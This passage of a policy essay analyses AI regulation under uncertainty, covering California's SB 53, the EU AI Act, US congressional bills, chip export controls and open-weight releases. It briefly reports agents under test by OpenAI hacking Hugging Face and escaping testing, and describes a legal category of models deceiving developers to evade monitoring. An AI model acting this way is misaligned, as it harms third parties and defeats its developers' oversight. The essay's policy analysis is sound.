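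## California's SB 53, a law meant to produce evidence

Washington dropped its reporting rule, but California adopted one in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not let the state block a model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation, it was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. California chose to gather information before deciding whether to restrict AI, and by December 2026 the law had been in force for almost a year.

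### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the problem behind such laws, which it called the evidence dilemma. Governments often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI systems before researchers have gathered much evidence about them. Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and if capabilities jump suddenly, it may be too late to reduce the risk.

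The problem resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but it is harder because AI changes so quickly that a study of one model may be out of date by the time regulators read it.

Governments can ease the dilemma by changing who has to produce the evidence and when. The Safety Report mentions early warning systems, rules that require safeguards once a risk appears, and rules that make developers show evidence of safety before release. SB 53 is a milder measure of this kind. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study of how to implement the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that developers are meant to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies are then meant to check the claims, and legislators to use the results to write better policies.

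### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have committed the state to much more than SB 53 does. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, build in a way to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

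He then asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, to propose workable rules (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). The following June, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". The report drew on history, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research, so it did not treat the absence of recorded harm as a reason to wait. State legislators were moving in a similar direction. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that new bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability than SB 1047 had.

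Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, but legislators cut it back before they passed it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers, and some kinds of incident counted only if they caused harm. Developers' risk assessments of models they use internally, which an earlier version would have made public, became confidential. All of these changes except the lower penalty directly reduced the evidence that the law could produce or the public could see.

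### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

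The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is an AI model. This is a test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources allow.

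Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. It must review the framework every year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can relax a safeguard up to 30 days before explaining why.

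When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would threaten security if published, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

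Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

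- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

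Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Employees in other roles have to rely on older California law, which mostly protects reports of lawbreaking.

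Only the attorney general can enforce the publishing and reporting duties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes the framework's voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague.

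The definitions of who and what the law covers are hard to change because only the legislature can do it. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. The only change the Office of Emergency Services can make by itself is to let developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead, if those are roughly equivalent or stricter. The law has no expiry date, but this is a small risk because the law restricts almost nothing.

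### What the first year produced

Much of what the public could read by late 2026 was similar in kind to what was available before the law. The legislature itself noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though inconsistently. SB 53 let outsiders accuse a company that departed from its framework of breaking the law as well as a promise. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation because the framework was public, but the vague wording gave OpenAI a defence.

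Verification is the weaker half of the law's "trust but verify" approach. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they can comply by reporting that they used none. The law also gives no state agency the power to test a model. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues concluded that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. They also wanted the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

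Even so, they consider SB 53 a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties to the organisations concerned make their doubts about verification more persuasive than their praise. The federal government may supply some of the missing checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

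The public knows least about incidents. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must send anonymised summaries to the legislature and the governor. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports the state has received, if any. If it has received none, that might be because little went wrong, the law's definition of an incident is narrow, or companies failed to report.

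The definition leaves out many useful warnings. Agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, with no reported deaths or injuries. The incident would therefore probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until it led to injury, death or a catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers.

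We can use the licensing example to estimate how much the definition matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has an 18% chance each year of injuring someone in a reportable way in the dangerous future, and no chance in the harmless future. If the probability of danger starts at 0.3, a year without reports lowers that probability only to 0.26, and the government keeps its defences.

Suppose that developers must also report near misses. The chance of at least one report in a year is 95% in the dangerous future and 20% in the harmless one. A year without reports lowers the probability of the dangerous future to about 3%, while a report raises it to 67%, so either result changes the government's choice. If waiting a year to act did no extra harm, the wider rule would be worth 5.7 points and the narrow one 1.6.

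### How much evidence is enough

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that holding regulation to a very high standard of proof can be dangerous. The available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can document familiar, measurable harms more easily than new ones. A high standard therefore leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s.

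The historical comparison is only partly convincing. A company's bad motive for requesting evidence does not make the request unreasonable, and the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker than the strong evidence doctors had by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer. But AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else does, just as tobacco companies knew more about their products than they told the public. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a weaker one for immediate restrictions.

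Casper and colleagues would also start with disclosure. They list 15 goals for regulation meant to produce evidence, including a register of models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 53 meets several of these at least partly, but it creates no register and requires no independent assessment.

Others fear that governments will act on too little evidence. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the blogger prof serious (2026), a chartered engineer, warns against rules that rest on conjecture about what AI might do. A plausible worry may become a fixed constraint before anyone understands how the harm would occur. The constraint may then prevent the experiments that would reveal the real risk, prolonging the uncertainty used to justify it. Engineers also design systems around a rule, and those designs may be harder to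 undo than the rule. Established companies may benefit, and politicians may feel they have acted while less dramatic problems get worse.

Most of these objections apply more to SB 1047 than to SB 53, which doesn't ban any experiments and exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. The worry about false comfort applies to both. prof serious criticizes speculative rules but wants the state to have more power to act on evidence than SB 53 gives California. The proposal is for an observatory that would collect reports of incidents and near misses, with a direct route to authorities that could quickly restrict a use or require changes to a system. California has no such route, and SB 53 doesn't cover most near misses.

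The remaining disagreement depends on whether dangerous systems will give warnings that outsiders can see. An observatory could respond in time if tests and near misses reveal the danger first. But a government that waits for evidence will act too late if the first clear sign is a catastrophe, or if only the developer sees earlier signs.

Some proposals set a time limit on learning. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), combines transparency rules with a three-year "national learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. Three years is a much smaller commitment than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected, but it is still long if capabilities improve quickly. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) would give a commission six months to make its first report. She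 would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies without waiting for that report. Her plan keeps more options open than Ball's, but it imposes costs before the commission has reported.

### The European Union's earlier commitment

The European Union committed itself sooner, with the European Commission proposing the AI Act in 2021, before chatbots became popular. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, describes how the EU later scrambled to modify the Act to address generative models. This supports the worry that early rules contain wrong assumptions, although legislators corrected this one before the Act passed in 2024.

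The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against hackers and report serious incidents. The Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas California's regulators can only recommend a change.

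These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, whereas SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

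The EU has also postponed the Act's duties on many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Legislators can therefore loosen an early commitment, but in this case they had to pass an amending law to do it.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had passed. Hashim and colleagues explain that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not become law.

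*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after publishing the longer draft it came from. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties much like those in SB 53, but with more verification. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would undergo an independent audit every year. Those that spend at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

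The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. This resembles the temporary restriction in the licensing example but has better safeguards against becoming permanent. However, a year-long evaluation would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and the developer could challenge them.

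The July bill would let the new regulator raise the thresholds for coverage by rule, but not lower them. The regulator could then adjust the thresholds if they came to cover harmless models, but not if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less compute or money. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on these subjects, and Trahan changed that clause in November. Hashim and colleagues describe her revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

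Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The licensing bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. But requiring approval only at release would do little about agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did.

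The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released draft text on 2 December, comes closest to addressing that problem. Government evaluators inside each company would test models before the company used them internally or released them to the public. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The federal testing body could limit how fast capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a minimum that states could exceed and says it is built to adapt as the technology changes.

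Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028.

| Law or proposal | Gathers information | Commits | Expires or can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | Developers must follow their own frameworks | No expiry; the legislature must change the definitions |
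| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports, official evaluations | Developers must reduce systemic risks; the Commission can restrict models | No expiry; the Commission can amend the compute threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Audits, incident reports, access for verifiers | Emergency orders | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; the regulator can only raise thresholds |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification | Approval before release | Approval applies to each model separately |
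| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testers inside companies | Safety standards, liability, limits on capability growth | Regulators set the limits; most duties start after 18 months |

If AI turns out to be harmless, SB 53 will have required some unnecessary paperwork, the FRONTIER Act would have wasted more money on audits, and the MONITOR Act would have delayed every advanced release. If AI turns out to be dangerous, SB 53 alone would give California reports but no power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would provide that power, but only after the Secretary found the danger imminent, which might be hard to show if people lost control of AI gradually. The SAFE AI Act's standing rules are better suited to that case, provided they take effect before control is lost.

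## Export controls on AI chips

The United States has had an AI nonproliferation policy since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has since revised the rules several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. This record gives some evidence of how long a restriction can hold back a determined rival, and of whether a government can undo the effects if it changes its mind.

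### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, set out the first rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, and BIS would refuse most applications. BIS also restricted the machines and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves.

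BIS justified the rules by saying that China was already using AI in military planning, supercomputers in weapons design and surveillance tools against its citizens. China deliberately combines civilian and military research, and sellers often couldn't tell where a chip would end up, so BIS restricted civilian buyers too. BIS considered the matter too urgent to invite public comment first. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year later.

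In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended licensing to most of the world in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Close allies faced few limits, while China and other rivals remained barred from buying the chips. The Carnegie Endowment says most countries fell into a middle tier and could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with America's. A company could import chips outside its country's cap if it proved that its data centres were secure and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights. BIS also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models.

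The evidence for this framework was more speculative than in 2022. BIS was mostly preparing for dangers it expected rather than responding to things it believed had already happened. It cited official assessments that AI could help people without specialist training build weapons of mass destruction, and noted that models might keep improving as developers made them larger.

Companies never had to comply with most of the framework, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

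The repeal left companies unsure which older rules still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the repeal may have let Chinese companies obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In guidance issued a year later, BIS (2026) said that such sales had needed a licence all along, because that requirement predated the abandoned framework.

Policy on direct sales to China also changed. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then let them resume that summer. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews sales of the stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and sales must not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to customers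 in the United States. If American customers had received a million of one chip, Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000, ten times the basic cap that the Biden framework had set for a friendly country like India.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold is about 760 chips. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres.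 BIS also formally removed most of the Biden framework, including its control on model weights.

BIS usually left its assumptions about China's alternatives unstated, but its choices suggest what they were.

| Decision | View of AI | View of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | AI already strengthens China's military and surveillance | China cannot soon make equivalent chips without foreign machines |
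| January 2025 framework | Larger models may soon help people build weapons | Most countries will accept American conditions rather than look elsewhere |
| May 2025 repeal | AI is mainly a market for America to lead | Partners may turn away if America restricts them |
| January 2026 rule | Staying ahead matters more than denying China all advanced chips | China can have some good chips if America keeps more and better ones |
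| November 2026 rule | Compute is valuable wherever the chips are | Chinese developers depend on chips they rent abroad |

### What the controls have achieved

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so every figure for the delay they caused is an estimate. Even the number of chips that reached China illegally is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

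Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that an operator ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for the Chinese company Alibaba. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made statements about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable.

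Estimates of Chinese chip production suggest a large shortage. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assumes that the Chinese company Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips is projected to fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output grows faster. The comparison is with Nvidia's worldwide sales, though, and China might need far fewer chips to train one dangerous model.

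The United States also has far more compute than China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says it has about seven times as much, while Parrack's estimate is nine times. The controls didn't cause all of this gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese developers also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without the controls, Alibaba would probably have fewer chips than Microsoft.

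Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are much smaller. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) described Chinese developers catching up through greater efficiency in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they could fall as much as nine months behind.

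A large gap in compute can produce only a short delay when technology improves quickly. Suppose that Chinese developers' effective compute, meaning their chips multiplied by efficiency gains, grows tenfold each year. If they start with a ninth of America's effective compute, they will reach today's American level in about 11 months. If stricter controls halved the number of chips they started with, they would need about 15 months, so the controls would delay China's best model by less than four months.

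RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. It concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress by raising its costs, even though American officials often took months to close loopholes they had been warned about. The delay to China's best model may therefore understate the controls' effect on its economy and armed forces. That delay matters more if the worry is that someone will use one model to build a weapon.

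The most direct evidence comes from Chinese laboratories, but it is mostly anonymous. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but had not finished training it. One source said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

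That source also blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on a more capable model's answers. Z.AI had therefore fallen behind schedule before the November rule could have had much effect. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through smuggling, distillation and espionage. A single figure in months combines all of these, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to chip controls.

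There is fairly strong evidence that China is short of compute, but only weak evidence that chip controls have delayed its best models by any particular number of months.

### What a change of policy can undo

The American government has shown that it can reverse a chip rule within months. It dropped the Biden framework before most of it applied, and it reopened H200 sales without new legislation. Nonproliferation is clearly reversible in the sense that officials can change the rules, but the consequences are harder to reverse.

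#### Chips already sold

The United States can't take back a chip once it is in China. But a chip, unlike a copied set of model weights, can do only a limited amount of work at once, and it loses value as newer ones arrive. Much of the harm from a mistaken sale therefore fades over perhaps five years.

BIS can more easily influence how chips in other countries are used. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't confiscate the chips, but an operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to find other customers. The Business Times reports that some Asian data centres have already approached American clients to replace Chinese demand.

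#### A rival's own industry

The most lasting consequence of export controls may be a Chinese chip industry, because its factories, trained engineers and loyal customers would remain after the controls were lifted. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) argues that controls were counterproductive because they encouraged China to develop its own technology. Scarcity can also encourage better methods. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times as large.

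But China was already spending heavily on chip factories before 2022, so the controls can't be responsible for the whole industry. BIS also anticipated that China would try to replace American chips, which is why it restricted chipmaking machines at the same time. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips while making it harder for them to do so. The estimates of Huawei's output suggest that the added difficulty still outweighed the added incentive, at least for the most advanced chips.

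Lifting controls may not restore the old trade relationship either. When the United States let H20 sales resume in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. China had learned that American policy could cut off its supply, and a new licence did not remove that risk.

#### The trust of other countries

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* warned that the Biden framework would shrink the market for American chips. The framework let some large operators place at most 25% of their AI computing power in middle-tier countries, and at most 7% in any one. Harithas (2025), of CSIS, thought these countries might build a modest AI industry together to reduce their dependence on the United States.

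The repeal removed the caps, but within eighteen months the administration, which had objected to ranking friendly countries, restricted chip exports to five of them. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* describes some businesses holding back investment in data centres because a later rule might trap it, and others hurrying to build first. Revising rules often helps a regulator correct mistakes but makes its promises less believable.

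### The encryption precedent

The effects of a restriction can outlast its repeal, as they did with the encryption controls that Kapoor and Narayanan also cite against restricting AI. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the decade companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found one such key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on about 250 computers.

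Meanwhile, foreign developers offered hundreds of encryption products, and programmers could publish code online or in books, so the controls did little to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it. In January 2000 the government largely gave up and let companies export most consumer products with keys of any length, after a review.

American companies could then ship strong encryption almost immediately, so most of the damage was reversible. But many websites kept supporting the old weak keys in case a visitor's software needed them. In 2015, fifteen years after the restriction ended, researchers discovered that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using these keys and read traffic that should have been secure.

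Critics of chip controls can fairly cite the encryption case as a warning about foreign substitutes and unexpected harm, but it is less useful for predicting how quickly substitutes will appear. A skilled programmer can write encryption software on an ordinary computer, whereas making an advanced chip requires a factory full of machines that only a few companies can build. Chip controls can therefore stay effective longer, but any rival industry they create will also be harder to reverse. Encryption is a closer comparison for controls on model weights, which people can copy as easily as other software.

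### Acting early or waiting

The best argument for acting early is that a government can later approve a sale it refused, but it can't recover chips it has let a rival buy. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the chance to secure an American lead won't last. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls, so its support is weak evidence by itself. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* adds that China already wants its own chip industry, and that selling it American technology would help it build one without changing that goal.

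Supporters of waiting reply that if a government cuts off a rival's chip supply before AI is very dangerous, the rival has years to find substitutes, and the government may have nothing left to withhold when the danger arrives. In the meantime, American chipmakers lose revenue that could pay for research. These supporters would rather keep China dependent on American chips and save the restriction for an emergency.

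Much of this disagreement is about timing. If decisive AI systems arrive by 2028, controls look like a good choice, because chips sold in 2026 will help train and run those systems and Huawei will probably still be far behind. If such systems arrive around 2050, the median date in the expert panel's forecast for AGI, today's chips will be long obsolete, while a Chinese industry that grew faster because of the controls could be mature. But dangerous hacking or biological capabilities may come well before AGI, so someone who accepts the later date could still support controls now.

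Waiting also works only if the government would cut off sales in an emergency. Chipmakers with large revenues in China would lobby against a cutoff, and China could stockpile chips as soon as it expected one. Enforcement has been slow in the past, so a late restriction seems less dependable than its supporters need it to be.

The purchases Chinese companies make when they are free to choose would be strong evidence of whether chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. If they bought large numbers of H200s and Huawei lost orders, sales would be preserving some of that dependence. If they bought H200s while Huawei kept growing at the same rate, sales would be adding to China's compute without slowing its own industry, and the argument for waiting would be much weaker. Beijing's response to the H20 suggests a third possibility, that the government will protect Huawei's market whatever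 Washington permits.

Analysts could use the November rule to measure the delay by comparing Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that mostly used chips in China, before and after the rule. If the first group's releases slowed much more, compute was probably the cause. If both groups slowed equally, the safeguards against distillation would be a more likely explanation, and officials would have less reason to credit the chip controls. The comparison would need at least a year of releases, and BIS would have to leave the rule unchanged for that long.

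## Releasing model weights to the public

Publishing model weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act in AI, because the weights can circulate forever. A chip sold by mistake, by comparison, loses most of its value within a few years. In 2024 the American government considered restricting the release of weights and decided to gather evidence first. Much of that evidence had arrived by late 2026, but by then most of the leading open-weight models came from China.

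### What a release gives up and what a ban would cost

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but users can pass theirs on directly. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

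A ban would also have drawbacks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some safety research requires access to weights, and that scientists can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once its developer retires it. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone. Small companies can adapt one instead of paying to train their own.

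### The 2024 decision to learn first

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency considered restricting or promoting open weights, but favored monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, because the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It added that a ban would cut off evidence, since outsiders learn a great deal from open models. It also noted that defenders had adapted open models into tools such as Security-BERT, which detects cyber threats while protecting private data.

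The plan had three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would support audits and research, and keep a list of risks with indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy the materials for a weapon. NTIA put special weight on what closed models could do, because open models were likely to match them within months or years.
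2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
3. **Act.** If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to models or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials.

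An appendix shows how this might work for weapons, using a grid of how much training a person would need to build one with AI's help and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials sold without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing.

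The grid was only a template, and NTIA set no actual thresholds. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also worried that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had released the model. Monitoring closed models was meant to solve this problem, but it could work only if somebody was ready to act before open models caught up.

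### Marginal risk, step by step

NTIA counted only marginal risks. A risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues had published a fuller, six-step method a few months earlier and applied it to attackers who use AI to find flaws in software.

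1. **Describe the threat.** Lone hackers, small groups or states could use a model to search for flaws automatically.
2. **Assess the risk without open models.** Attackers already had free tools, including programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. **Assess existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of security, search their own code for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
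4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. A closed model might not be much safer, because its developer can't easily tell a criminal's search from a legitimate one.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They could use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

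Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in 2024. But the method can also weigh against openness. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model and run it on a laptop.

They acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline causes another problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. If a regulator approved any model that added no more than 10% to the risk from models already public, ten releases in a row could multiply that risk by about 2.6.

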